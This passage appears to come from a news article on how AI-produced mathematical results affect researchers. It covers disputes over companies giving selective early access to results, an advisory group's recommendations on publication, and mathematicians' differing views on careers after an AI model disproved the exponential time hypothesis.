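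In *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that a small group of American physicists was seeking preferred access to models and computing from the three leading AI companies. He also heard that an invitation-only workshop limited some sessions to academics, because participants feared that the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit Tao's warning that researchers now have a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

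AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing results, objects to another kind of early access, in which a company chooses particular people to see results first, as OpenAI did with its physics committee. It recommended that companies stop doing this because it creates unequal access, lends the company the reputation of the people it picks, and may bias the selection. The group would rather companies post results in ordinary scientific repositories, with Lean proofs and details of how they chose the problems, and fund the experts who have to study the results. OpenAI has promised to fund a conference on the exponential time hypothesis and has given $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and physics.

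### Careers built on open problems

The early effects on researchers are known mostly from interviews. Pingali said that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt. References in the October manuscripts suggest how strongly the release affected some specialisms. Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, was the most cited author, with 120 citations across 37 manuscripts. The citations show that his work was useful, but 37 papers drawing on it also appeared in one day. A small field might otherwise have taken years to write that many.

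The three organisers of the exponential time review gave students very different advice in an AFP interview published by The Standard. Williams said the field was at the start of a major revolution and was "absolutely worth going into". Paturi would also encourage students to join, provided they learn to use the tools while developing their own judgement. He thinks people can still decide what direction frontier research should take.

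Impagliazzo was much less confident. Researchers used to both solve problems and do the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He now expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people the rest, though the following year's models might take over that work too. He would have preferred a person to disprove his hypothesis, because a person could have explained the thinking behind the proof, which he considers often more valuable than the solution. He said the nearest substitute is access to the model itself, but OpenAI had not released the model that found the proof.
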